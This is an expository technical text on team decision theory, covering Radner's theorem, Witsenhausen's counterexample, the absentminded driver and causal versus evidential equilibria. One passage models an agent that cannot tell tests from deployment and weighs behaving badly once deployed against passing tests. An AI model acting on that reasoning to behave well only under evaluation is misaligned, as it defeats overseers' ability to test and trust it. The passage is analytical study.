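This cost is convex but has a kink wherever the two actions are equal. If both members choose 0, the cost is 2. A member that moves alone to a small positive number x saves about 2x on its own squared term but adds 3x for the mismatch, so neither member moves. If both moved to 1, the cost would be 0.

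The cost must also be convex in the actions jointly, not just in each one separately. Suppose the cost is a₁² + a₂² − 4a₁a₂, with both actions between −1 and 1. When both actions are 0, either member raises the cost by changing its action alone, but the cost falls from 0 to −2 if both change to 1.

The guarantee does not hold for discrete choices because two actions cannot be averaged. Letting the members randomise makes their choices continuous but does not make the problem convex. In the A and B example, the product of the two probabilities in the payoff 1 − p − q + 3pq has the same effect as the product in the cost above.

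Yüksel and Saldi show that the theorem still holds if the cost is convex on average, given everything the members observe between them, rather than in every state. In their example, the cost is not convex in a tenth of the states, but the members cannot tell those states from a much larger group in which it is convex. The average over both groups together is convex, so the guarantee still holds.

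### A team with two signals

A quadratic example separates the cost of missing information from the cost of a bad equilibrium. The cost is

a₁² + a₂² + 2q·a₁a₂ − 2a₁s₁ − 2a₂s₂,

where q is between −1 and 1, which makes the cost strictly convex. Each member wants its action to track its own signal, and when q is positive it is expensive for both actions to be large in the same direction. Member 1 sees only s₁ and member 2 sees only s₂. The signals are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r.

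Member 1 minimises the expected cost given s₁. Setting the derivative with respect to a₁ to zero gives

a₁ = s₁ − q·E[a₂ | s₁].

Suppose member 2 uses the rule a₂ = b·s₂. With jointly normal signals, member 1's best estimate of s₂ is r·s₁, so its best reply is a₁ = (1 − qrb)s₁. The problem is symmetric, so both members use the same multiple if b = 1 − qrb. This gives b = 1/(1 + qr), and therefore

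aᵢ = sᵢ/(1 + qr).

Radner's theorem implies that this pair of rules is the team optimum and the only person-by-person optimum, even if members can also use nonlinear rules.

With any common multiple b, the expected cost is b²(2 + 2qr) − 4b. Its minimum is −2/(1 + qr), which is −1.6 when q and r are both ½. A unified agent that saw both signals would choose a₁ = (s₁ − qs₂)/(1 − q²), and the same formula with the signals swapped for a₂. Its expected cost would be −2(1 − qr)/(1 − q²), or −2 for the same values. The team's expected cost is 0.4 higher only because each agent lacks the other's signal. A unified agent that had to choose both rules in advance, with each rule using only one signal, could not do better than −1.6.

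The loss can be written for any q and r as

2q²(1 − r²) / [(1 − q²)(1 + qr)].

It is zero if q = 0, because the members' actions then don't interact. It also shrinks to zero as r approaches 1, because each member can then infer the other's signal from its own.

A member might try to imitate the unified agent by using its rule with an estimate of the unseen signal. When q = r = ½, the unified rule is a₁ = (4s₁ − 2s₂)/3, and replacing s₂ with s₁/2 gives a₁ = s₁. If both members do this, the expected cost is −1.5, which is worse than the −1.6 they get when each multiplies its own signal by 0.8. Member 1 should choose the smaller action because the unified rule assumes that the second action responds to s₁, which member 2 doesn't see. Each member has to plan for what its partner will actually know.

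More information never raises the lowest cost a team can reach, but how a fixed amount of information is spread among members can change that cost. Ui discusses a result from Jacques Crémer (1990) on whether members should share one noisy report or receive separate ones. Suppose both actions should track the same unknown quantity, which replaces both signals in the cost. The quantity has variance 1, and each report has an error of variance 1. If q = ½, the lowest expected cost is −0.8 with independent errors and −0.67 with a shared error, because a shared error moves both actions in the same wrong direction. If q = −½, so that matching actions help each other, the shared report is better, with an expected cost of −2 compared with −1.33 for separate reports.

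### When an action is also a message

Radner's proof fails when one member's action affects what another sees, because changing the first member's rule then also changes the second member's signals. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a small example that shows how much this can matter. It has two members, normally distributed uncertainty and a quadratic cost, and control theorists had reason to expect the best rules to be linear.

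The problem starts with a random number x that has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Member 1 sees x exactly and can move it to a new value, for a penalty of k² times the square of the distance. Member 2 sees the new value plus random noise with variance 1, and can then subtract any number from the new value without penalty. The team also receives a penalty equal to the square of what remains.

Başar points out in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* that the team is equivalent to a single agent that acts twice and forgets its first observation. The first action has the purposes of bringing the number closer to zero and making it easier for member 2 to read. These purposes can conflict, because a number that is easy to read may be far from zero.

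The standard parameters are σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If member 1 does nothing, member 2 estimates x from its noisy reading, and the expected cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615. If member 1 moves x to zero, the expected cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) confirms that the best linear rules have an expected cost of 0.96, barely less than doing nothing. Member 1 can achieve this by removing either about 4 percent or about 96 percent of x.

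Both are person-by-person optima, meaning that neither member can improve on 0.96 by changing only its own rule, even to a nonlinear one. If member 2 multiplies its reading by a fixed number, member 1's cost is a quadratic function of the new value, so member 1's best reply is linear. If member 1's rule is linear, the new value and the reading are jointly normal, so member 2's best estimate is also linear. In a third linear equilibrium, member 1 removes about 70 percent of x and the expected cost is about 1.18, which is worse than if member 1 did nothing.

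The two best linear rules also show that the problem is not convex. Each has a cost of 0.96, but their average, which removes half of x, has a cost of about 1.11 even with member 2's best reply.

The team can do much better if both members change at the same time. Suppose member 1 moves every positive number to 4 and every negative number to −4. The size of x averages about 4, so the moves are typically moderate, and their expected cost is about 0.363. Member 2 only has to tell whether the number is 4 or −4. Since the two values are eight noise standard deviations apart, it is wrong only about three times in 100,000. Zhu and Başar prove that this pair costs less than 0.3742, and tuning the two values and member 2's reply lowers the cost to about 0.3648.

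Rules with more levels can lower the cost further because member 1 doesn't have to move the number as far, but the levels must stay far enough apart for member 2 to distinguish them. Kron, Gattami and colleagues reached a cost of 0.16692462 in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) without assuming any particular shape for the rules, and later searches have found only small improvements. The commonly quoted 0.167 is therefore the cost of the best known rule. Zhu and Başar note that nobody has found an exact formula for the best rules, so a lower cost may be possible.

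| Arrangement at σ = 5, k = 0.2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Member 1 moves x to zero | 1 |
| Member 1 does nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rules | 0.96 |
| Best two-level rule | about 0.3648 |
| Kron and colleagues' rule | about 0.1669 |
| Member 2 also sees x | 0 |

In the last row, member 1 does nothing and member 2 subtracts x. Missing information therefore accounts for at most 0.167 of the linear team's cost of 0.96. The remaining 0.79 or more comes from poor coordination, because the team is in the wrong equilibrium. In the quadratic team, missing information caused the whole loss.

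In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) found exactly when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most ½, they are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if the penalty for moving the number is large enough. When σ = 5, the threshold is about k = 1.98, far above the standard value of 0.2. Lu and Li prove that below the threshold, the ratio between the new value and x under an optimal rule does not approach a limit as x grows. This rules out an exact formula made from finitely many polynomial pieces, among many other kinds. Simple rules could still come very close to optimal.

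Not every problem with messages has this difficulty. Başar compares Witsenhausen's problem with one in which the cost function penalizes the size of member 1's signal and member 2 has to estimate the original x. The best rules in that problem are linear, even though member 2 still doesn't know what member 1 saw. He attributes the difference to the cost function, which in Witsenhausen's problem contains a product of the two members' decisions. Yüksel and Saldi show that neither problem is convex. Without convexity, a person-by-person optimum isn't guaranteed to be the best solution, but a particular one may be.

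Adding a third member creates more ways for the team to get stuck. In Zhu and Başar's version, the middle member also reads a noisy value and moves the number before passing it on. With linear rules for the first two members, they find three local minima at the standard parameters. If the first two members each do part of the work, the expected cost is about 0.901. If the first does nearly all of it, or if both leave it to the last member, the expected cost is about 0.958. The shared arrangement is the best of the three only when the variance of x is between about 21.9 and 28.2, and at either end the best rules change abruptly. A team that adjusted its rules gradually as conditions changed could therefore end up with rules that were no longer the best.

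### Partially nested information

The guarantee can return if information is partially nested, meaning that whenever one member's action affects what another observes, the second member also has all the information the first one used. Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu showed in 1972 that teams with this property, quadratic costs and normally distributed uncertainty have linear optimal rules. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, place this result between Radner's static teams and Witsenhausen's problem.

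The second member knows the first member's rule and the information that went into it, so it can calculate the first member's action and remove that action's effect from its own observation. The rest of the observation depends only on chance, so the dynamic team becomes a static one. The first member also has no reason to use its action as a message, because the second already has the information. Yüksel and Saldi extend the argument to other convex costs, provided the conversion to a static team leaves the cost unchanged.

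The conversion affects what counts as an equilibrium. Suppose the cost is (a₁ − 1)² + a₂² and member 2 sees a₁ before it acts. There is no other uncertainty, so the information is partially nested. Member 2's rule is to choose 0 if a₁ is 0 and 10 otherwise. If member 1 chooses 0, the cost is 1, and any other choice would raise it to at least 100. After seeing a₁ = 0, member 2's best action is also 0. Member 1's choice of 0 and member 2's rule are therefore a person-by-person optimum, although a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0 would reduce the cost to 0.

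The bad equilibrium has the same fault as Stop with L, a bad response at a point that play never reaches. In the static version, member 2's choice stays fixed at 0 when member 1 deviates, so member 1 moves to 1. Requiring a best action after every possible observation would also remove the bad equilibrium.

Partially nested information does not help if the cost function isn't convex. The A and B example has partially nested information, because neither sub-agent's action affects what the other sees, but BB is still an equilibrium.

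### Why finding the team optimum is hard

Radner's theorem does not apply to the many practical teams that have a finite set of signals and actions. John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that finding the optimum of a general static team is NP-hard. In *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Lall contrasts this result with the easy normal and quadratic case.

Checking for a person-by-person optimum is much easier. Suppose two members each have ten possible signals and three possible actions. Each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules, so there are about 3.5 billion pairs of rules. But if one member's rule is fixed, the other can find its best reply by comparing three actions for each of its ten signals. This is a practical reason to settle for a sub-agent equilibrium, though it might be a poor one.

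The problem becomes harder if the members act repeatedly and receive new private signals between actions. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete with as few as two members, even over a limited number of steps. This means that planning is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time, and that no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. For a single decision maker who has noisy observations but remembers all of them, the planning problem is in a lower class, PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

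### One coordinator who issues rules

Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published a method in 2013 that turns a team into a single decision maker when its members have some information in common. They imagine a coordinator who sees only this common information. At each step, the coordinator gives each member a rule, which the member applies to its private information to choose an action.

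The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because the instructions depend only on common information and every member can work them out. Each team strategy corresponds to a coordinator strategy and vice versa, so treating the problem as the coordinator's doesn't change the best performance the team can achieve. The coordinator has perfect recall because it remembers all the common information from earlier steps. Dynamic programming applies, with the coordinator's beliefs about both the state and the members' private information replacing an observed state.

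Suppose two members each see one private bit at every step, choose between two actions, and then tell each other everything. A rule assigns an action to each value of the bit, so each member has four possible rules and the coordinator chooses among 16 pairs of rules at each step. If the members never shared anything, each would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories of private bits by the tenth step, and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for that step alone. Even with sharing, the coordinator's planning problem can be large, because it must cover many possible beliefs.

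The method removes equilibria like BB because the coordinator can change several members' rules at once. In the A and B example, it would compare all four pairs and choose AA. But the method saves no work there, because a coordinator with no common information to observe is a unified agent that chooses the whole strategy in advance. The same is true of Witsenhausen's problem, where the members share no information after the start and the coordinator must search over the same pairs of rules.

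### Limiting the loss without finding the optimum

For some problems, the λ/(1 + μ) bound from Berker and colleagues shows how bad a sub-agent equilibrium can be, even when the optimum is too hard to find. They adapted it from Tim Roughgarden's work on the price of anarchy, the ratio between the best outcome and what separate players reach in equilibrium. The bound works well if each sub-agent can secure a reasonable share of the best payoff by doing its part of a good plan, whatever the others do.

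For example, two searchers are choosing among three sites. Sites X and Y each contain something worth 1, and Z is empty. Searcher 1 can go to X or Y, and searcher 2 can go to X or Z. The payoff is the total value they find, and searching the same site twice adds nothing. The best plan sends searcher 1 to Y and searcher 2 to X, for a payoff of 2. If either follows this plan, the payoff is at least 1 whatever the other does. The bound's condition therefore holds with λ = ½ and μ = 0, so every sub-agent equilibrium has at least half the best payoff. The payoff is exactly half when searcher 1 goes to X and searcher 2 goes to Z. This is an equilibrium because searcher 1 would find the same amount at Y, and searcher 2 would add nothing by joining searcher 1 at X.

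The bound guarantees little if one member's effort is worthless without the other's, as in the A and B example when the payoff for AA is very large. It also assumes that payoffs are never negative, so it does not apply directly to costs like those in Witsenhausen's problem.

Berker and colleagues combine the bound with a limit on how much forgetting can reduce the payoff. If a run never visits the same information set twice and there is a single chance move with n outcomes, full memory can multiply the best payoff by at most n. With λ = ½, μ = 0 and three outcomes, the worst sub-agent equilibrium therefore achieves at least a sixth of the best payoff available to a unified agent with full memory. Poor coordination accounts for a factor of at most two, and lost information for at most three.

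The bound applies to every evidential equilibrium, and to every causal equilibrium if no run visits an information set twice. If a run can visit one twice (absentmindedness), there can be additional causal equilibria that the bound does not cover.

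## Steps that cannot tell how far they have come

In most of the problems so far, each sub-agent acts at most once in a run. Under absentmindedness, a sub-agent can act several times without knowing how often it has acted before. So when one sub-agent changes its choice while the others keep theirs, it is unclear whether it changes only its action at the present visit or the rule it follows at every visit. These two readings lead to different equilibria.

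### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver sits in a bar planning the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a bad area and is worth 0, the second leads home and is worth 4, and passing both leads to a motel and is worth 1. The exits look alike, and a driver who reaches one can't remember whether they have already passed the other, so the two exits form a single information set.

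A driver who can't randomise has only two plans. Always leaving gives a payoff of 0 and always continuing gives 1, so the driver plans to continue. But when they reach an exit, they think it equally likely to be the first or the second, because the plan takes them past both. Leaving now has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so the driver wants to abandon the plan. Yet they have learned nothing, since they knew they would reach an exit, and their preferences haven't changed. They would abandon the new plan too, because if they always leave, this must be the first exit, and it would be better to continue and leave at the next.

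Now suppose the driver can randomise and continues with probability p at each exit. The expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = ⅔, where it is 4/3. Even a coin toss at each exit gives 1.25, more than either pure plan.

Randomising can help here only because of absentmindedness, a result Piccione and Rubinstein credit to a 1957 paper by J. R. Isbell. If no run reaches the same information set twice, the expected payoff is linear in the action probabilities at each information set. The decision maker can then replace each random choice with a best action, one information set at a time, without lowering the expected payoff. This argument fails for the driver because the payoff contains p² and so is not linear in p.

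### Re-planning at an exit

Suppose the driver sets out with p = ⅔. Every trip reaches the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second, so a fraction 1/(1 + ⅔) = ⅗ of all arrivals are at the first. If the driver uses this fraction as the probability of being at the first exit and chooses a new p for the present exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

⅗(4p − 3p²) + ⅖(4 − 3p).

The maximum is 1.8, at p = ⅓, while keeping p = ⅔ gives 1.6. The plan that was best at the bar therefore no longer looks best at the exit.

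But a driver who used p = ⅓ for the whole trip would earn only 1. The calculation at the exit assumes that the driver has been continuing with probability ⅔ and will continue with probability ⅓ from now on. A driver who reasons this way at every exit would already have used ⅓ at the first.

The only value such a driver would not want to change is p = 4/9, which earns 32/27, or about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if the decision maker never wants to re-plan the rest of the run. Only p = 4/9 is time consistent in this sense, and it earns less than the optimal p = ⅔.

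### Holding the other exit fixed

The conflict disappears if the driver controls only the choice at the present exit and expects to continue with probability ⅔ at the other one. Leaving now yields 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so its expected payoff is ⅗ × 0 + ⅖ × 4 = 8/5. Continuing from the first exit leads to the second, where the driver expects ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, and continuing from the second yields 1. The expected payoff of continuing is therefore ⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1 = 8/5. The driver is indifferent between leaving and continuing, and so has no reason to depart from p = ⅔.

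No other value of p is stable in this sense. A driver who always leaves would gain by continuing once, one who always continues would gain by leaving, and for every remaining p one of the two actions is strictly better. Piccione and Rubinstein call this test the modified multiself approach and prove that every unified optimum passes it.

The approach also supports the optimum in another of their examples, where the best strategy doesn't randomise. An agent takes three steps and can't tell the first from the second. The sequence L, L, L is worth 1, L, R, R is worth 3, and any other sequence is worth 0. Always choosing L is best. An agent that re-plans at one of the first two steps thinks it has a one-half chance of being at the second, so switching to R from then on appears to be worth 1.5. If it can change only the present step, R is worth 0, because the agent will choose L at the last step.

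### What the driver can control

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. They say a driver at one exit can decide what to do only there, and knows that the same reasoning applies at the other exit. In a companion paper, *The Forgetful Passenger*, they add that the plan that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the exit. They accept that choosing exit by exit may not lead to the best plan in other problems, so the driver has to coordinate the choices before setting out.

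Itzhak Gilboa reached a similar conclusion by changing the model. He replaced the driver with two agents, each equally likely to face the first exit, who take each other's behaviour as given. If they continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected payoff is

2p₁ + 2p₂ − 3p₁p₂.

When the two probabilities are equal, this is the driver's original payoff, and the only equilibrium with equal probabilities has both at ⅔. It is also an equilibrium for one agent to always continue and the other to always leave, which gives a payoff of 2. The driver can't do this because the same rule applies at both exits. Lambert and colleagues cite Barton Lipman's view that Gilboa agrees in substance with Aumann, Hart and Perry.

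Gilboa held that modellers should never put two points on the same path into one information set. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) also excludes such sets and proposes calling the restriction the "Heraclitus property". It recommends keeping the driver's story separate from any formal model of it.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) objects to re-planning, using an example in which no step repeats. A decision maker can take 3 immediately or enter a gamble that comes up left or right with equal probability. After seeing the result, she can stop with 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the result and has to guess it. A correct guess pays 5 after left and 6 after right, and a wrong one pays 0. The best plan is to enter the gamble, stop after left, and go on after right and guess "right", which earns 4 on average. If she sees left,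 she may be tempted to go on and guess "left" for 5. But her later self won't know that the plan has changed and will guess "right", which pays 0.

Battigalli's constrained time consistency tests whether the decision maker can gain by changing her present action together with actions at information sets the original plan never reaches. Every unified optimum passes this test. The test rules out the earlier equilibrium Stop with L, because the step after Go is never reached and the decision maker can switch to Go and R together. It doesn't rule out BB, where play reaches both information sets. In Battigalli's own example, she can also pass the test with a plan worth only 3.5, going on only after left and guessing left.

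Replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out that an agent may be unable to pass on what it knows but still able to pass on an order. An officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery can still tell it to fire. They sort the proposals by whether there is a planning stage and whether the driver can control later visits.

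| Proposal | What the driver can change at an exit | Stable probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann, Hart and Perry | This exit only, after a planning stage | ⅔ |
| Gilboa | This exit only, with no planning stage | ⅔ if both agents act alike |
| Battigalli | This exit, and steps the plan never reaches | ⅔ |
| Joseph Halpern | Both exits, but only on reaching the first | ⅔ |
| Full re-planning | This exit and any later one | 4/9 |

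They doubt Halpern's assumption in particular. A driver who wants to change the plan might take that as a sign that this is the first exit, but a driver who is happy with the plan has no such reason to rule out the second. They also ask why a driver should treat a change of action as a single event when the same situation may come up again.

Piccione and Rubinstein's reply includes a version of the problem in which the driver explicitly controls later exits. At each exit, a computer program continues with probability ⅔ and otherwise leaves. The driver can accept the program's choice or permanently replace the program with one that continues with some other probability p*. If the driver believes they accepted the program at any earlier exit, replacing it now has a higher expected payoff than accepting its choice for every p* between 0 and ⅔. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as evidence that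 the model is ambiguous.

The replacement program also gives the driver an option that the original problem lacks, and a driver who knows about it in advance should plan to use it. If p* = ⅓, replacing the program with probability ¼ whenever asked earns 1.375, more than the original optimum of 4/3. The gain is possible because a driver who is asked at the second exit must have accepted the program at the first. This supports Battigalli's view that the model should include any means of influencing later steps. Once the tree includes this option, the unified agent and the driver at the exit no longer disagree.

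Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. They accept that a driver who can commit to the best plan at the outset should do so, but they think theory alone can't determine what a driver controls at an exit.

### Causal and evidential equilibria

Later work treats the two readings as separate definitions. Let U(b) be the expected payoff of a behaviour strategy b. An evidential deviation at an information set I replaces b's action probabilities with another distribution at every visit to I. A strategy is an evidential equilibrium if no evidential deviation at any single information set raises U.

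A causal deviation changes the action at one visit and keeps b everywhere else, including at other visits to I. The value of taking action a is

V(a) = Σ P(h) × U(b | h, a).

The sum runs over the nodes h in I. P(h) is the probability of reaching h under b, and U(b | h, a) is the expected payoff from taking a at h and following b afterwards. A strategy is a causal equilibrium if, at every information set, each action it uses has the highest V available there.

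The names come from two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence of what the agent does in identical situations, while causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. Tewolde and colleagues note that a causal deviation can produce behaviour that no behaviour strategy describes, because the agent acts differently at visits it can't tell apart.

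Every unified optimum is an evidential equilibrium, by the argument given earlier for sub-agent equilibria. Every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one, because if some action had a higher V than an action in use, shifting a little probability from the action in use to the better one at every visit would raise U. Causal and evidential equilibria are the same when there is no absentmindedness, and evidential equilibria are the same as unified optima when there is only one information set.

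*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which all three sets differ. An agent chooses L, C or R at an information set it may meet twice, and X or Y at another. It earns 5 for L, then R, then X, and 1 for R, then Y. If l, r, x and y are the probabilities of choosing L, R, X and Y, the expected payoff is 5lrx + ry.

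- C with X earns 0. It is a causal equilibrium, because changing one visit never produces both L and R. It isn't an evidential equilibrium, because mixing L and R equally at every visit earns 5/4.
- R with Y earns 1. It is an evidential equilibrium, because changing the rule at either information set alone doesn't help.
- An equal mix of L and R, with X, earns 5/4. It is the unified optimum.

### Always leaving at the first exit

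A highway with three exits gives a simpler example of a bad causal equilibrium. The payoff is 6 for leaving at the third exit and 0 otherwise. If the driver continues past each exit with probability p, the expected payoff is 6p²(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 8/9 at p = ⅔.

If the driver always leaves, any exit they reach must be the first. Continuing just once would take them to the second exit, where they would leave and still get 0, so always leaving is a causal equilibrium even though it is the worst possible strategy. It isn't an evidential equilibrium, because a driver who changes the rule for every exit can move to p = ⅔. In BB, two different sub-agents had to change together, but here the same sub-agent has to change at two successive visits.

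Trembles remove this equilibrium. If the driver continues by mistake with a small probability ε, continuing has a value V of 12ε(1 − ε), while leaving has a value of 6ε². Other bad causal equilibria survive trembles because a single deviation causes a definite loss. This happens in a test problem modelled on those in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Once deployed, an agent earns 10 for bad behaviour and 1 for good behaviour. Before that, the tester runs a test with probability ⅘ and, if the agent passes, a second test with probability ⅘. Bad behaviour in a test ends the run with 0. The agent can't tell tests from deployment.

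If the agent behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is

(10 − 9g)(⅕ + 4g/25 + 16g²/25).

Always behaving badly earns 2. One good action would lower this to 1.8, since the agent would probably fail the next test or waste its chance in deployment. Always behaving badly is therefore a causal equilibrium, even with a small tremble. But behaving well about 55 percent of the time earns about 2.43, because the agent then has a reasonable chance of passing two tests in a row.

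### Causal equilibria as stationary points

Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that causal equilibria are exactly the first-order stationary points of the expected payoff U, known as KKT points after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. At these strategies, no small permitted change in the probabilities raises the payoff at first order. Every action played with positive probability therefore has a derivative of U at least as high as that of any other action at the same information set.

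The proof uses the fact that V(a) is the derivative of U with respect to the probability of a. Increasing this probability slightly affects every visit, but the first-order effect is the sum of the effects of changing each visit separately. V(a) also equals the expected number of visits times the expected payoff of choosing a on a visit. With c for continuing and e for leaving, the two-exit driver's payoff is 4ce + c². At c = ⅔ and e = ⅓, both derivatives are 8/3. The driver reaches 5/3 exits on average, and each action has an expected payoff of 8/5 per visit, so the product is also 8/3.

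A stationary point can be a maximum, a minimum or neither. With three exits, the derivative of 6p²(1 − p) is zero at p = 0, where the payoff is lowest. The derivatives are also zero at an information set that play never reaches, so this definition does not restrict behaviour there, which is why Stop with L satisfies it.

When there are other players, a causal equilibrium can even be the worst possible reply. Lambert and colleagues describe an absentminded driver fleeing a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or at the end of the highway. A camera covers the second exit, so leaving there always fails. The driver earns 1 by escaping. If the driver continues at each exit with probability p and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, the driver's expected payoff is p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is convex in p, so the driver always has a pure best reply. The policeman would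 exploit any pure strategy, so the game has no ordinary equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

This game does have a causal equilibrium, with p about 0.618 and q about 0.447. The driver then escapes 38 percent of the time, but would escape 55 percent of the time against the same policeman by always leaving at the first exit. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has a causal equilibrium, including one that survives trembles. A game with several players may have no evidential equilibrium, as in this example.

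### How hard each kind is to find

A single decision maker always has all three kinds of solution, but they differ in how hard they are to compute. In the table, high precision means the permitted error may shrink exponentially with the size of the tree, and coarse precision means it shrinks only polynomially. The results come from Tewolde and colleagues, who combine their own proofs with earlier ones.

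| Solution for one decision maker | High precision | Coarse precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unified optimum (can it reach a target payoff?) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evidential equilibrium, with a fixed number of actions per information set | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS is the class of problems that a computer can solve by making local improvements until none remains. Each improvement is easy to find, but there may be an enormous number of them. CLS is a similar class for problems with continuous choices, and researchers believe it is smaller. If the number of actions per information set can grow, no polynomial-time method finds evidential equilibria, even to coarse precision, unless two complexity classes that researchers believe are different are in fact the same.

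Checking a causal equilibrium is also easier, because a computer only has to compare V for each action. To check an evidential equilibrium, it must maximise a polynomial over all possible probabilities at an information set.

These results concern finding any equilibrium, whether or not it is a good one. The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues shows that deciding whether some causal or evidential equilibrium reaches a target payoff is NP-hard. The difficulty is practical too. In the 2026 study, a commercial solver looking for the unified optimum finished on only 28 percent of 61 test problems, while methods that look for causal equilibria handled trees with millions of nodes.

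Finding the unified optimum is NP-hard even without absentmindedness, but Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) study easier cases. The optimum can be found in polynomial time if the decision maker forgets only its own past actions, or things it could work out from them, and never forgets what it has learned about chance. They extend this result to problems that take this form once their actions are reordered, and show that any problem without absentmindedness can be rewritten in this form, though the result may be exponentially larger. A problem whose optimum is easy to compute can still have a bad sub-agent equilibrium. The A and B example already has this form, and BB is still an equilibrium.

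### The value of recall

How much forgetting lowers the best possible payoff is a separate question from how bad an equilibrium can be. Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as the best payoff with full memory divided by the best payoff without it. For the two-exit driver it is 3, because a driver who can count exits can earn 4, while one who can't earns at most 4/3 on average.

With full memory, the decision maker here regains only what it once knew. In one of their examples, the best payoff is ⅔ with forgetting, 3/2 with full memory, and 2 if the decision maker also sees a chance move that was hidden in the original problem. The value of recall is 3/2 divided by ⅔, or 9/4. It excludes the further rise to 2, which comes from seeing the chance move.

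The loss can come only from absentmindedness or chance moves. Berker and colleagues bound the loss from absentmindedness alone by considering the path to a particular end point. At each information set that the path passes through more than once, a forgetful agent can randomize over actions in the same proportions as they occur there on the path. It then reaches the end point with a probability they call α. For example, if the path continues twice and then leaves, α is ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/27. An agent with full memory can reach the best end point for certain, so the value of recall is at most 1/α for that end point.

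With three exits, this bound is 27/4, which is exact because full memory earns 6 and the best forgetful strategy earns 8/9. With two exits, the bound is 4 but the true ratio is 3, because the forgetful driver also earns something by passing both exits.

The loss can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Berker and colleagues describe an agent called Lenny, who must choose L for the first n/2 rounds and R for the rest, but whose memory resets every round. A mistake ends the run with a score of 0, and a run with no mistakes scores 1. Lenny's best strategy is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The value of recall is therefore 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for ten rounds, which equals the bound.

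When chance is the only source of loss, the bound depends on how many combinations of chance outcomes can occur in a run. With full memory, a pure strategy leads to one end point for each combination. A forgetful agent can still aim for the end point that contributes most to the expected payoff. If there are at most β combinations, it therefore gets at least 1/β of the full-memory payoff.

Two coin tosses in a row give β = 4, but if the second toss happens only after heads, β = 3. Dory's task is to copy one of n chance outcomes twice. Her best payoff falls from 1 to 1/n, so the task reaches the bound exactly.

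When both sources are present, the value of recall is at most the largest β divided by the smallest α. For example, with three chance outcomes and a smallest α of ¼, full memory can multiply the best payoff by at most 12. These bounds are useful because computing the value of recall exactly is NP-hard.

They apply to the best forgetful strategy. The λ and μ condition described earlier extends them to evidential equilibria, but it can't cover every causal equilibrium. In the three-exit driver example, always leaving is a causal equilibrium that earns 0, and no finite multiple of 0 reaches the 8/9 available without extra memory.

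## What a sub-agent should infer from being called

The absentminded driver estimates a ⅗ chance of being at the first exit from having reached an exit. A sub-agent with a perfect memory can also learn something from being called, because more sub-agents get a turn in some states of the world than in others. Even if this inference is correct, sub-agents who act on it may jointly make a choice that a unified agent would reject.

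### Psy-Kosh's problem

*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an example. Ten people who care about the same charity go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one person picked at random becomes a decider, and on tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider then says yes or no. If all deciders say yes, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If all say no, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

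Before the toss, a joint yes is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000 = 550 and a joint no is worth 700, so a unified agent would choose no.

Becoming a decider is evidence that the coin landed tails. Each person has a 90 percent chance of becoming a decider on tails and 10 percent on heads, so by Bayes' rule a decider should be 90 percent sure of tails. A joint yes now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. Every decider can do the same calculation. If they all act on it, they all say yes, and the charity gets $550 on average.

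The 90 percent is correct, but it is a mistake to use it to evaluate a change that everyone makes together. Each person is not a decider in half of all runs, and the coin landed heads in 90 percent of those. In that half, a joint yes is worth only 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190. A rule that everyone follows affects both halves, so a joint yes is worth the average of 910 and 190, which is 550. A decider who compares 910 with 700 counts only the half in which they are a decider.

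### Two equilibria

A decider who controls only one vote faces a different comparison. The table gives the expected donation for a decider who is 90 percent sure of tails.

| | This decider says yes | This decider says no |
|---|---|---|
| Any other deciders say yes | 910 | 70 |
| Any other deciders say no | 10 | 700 |

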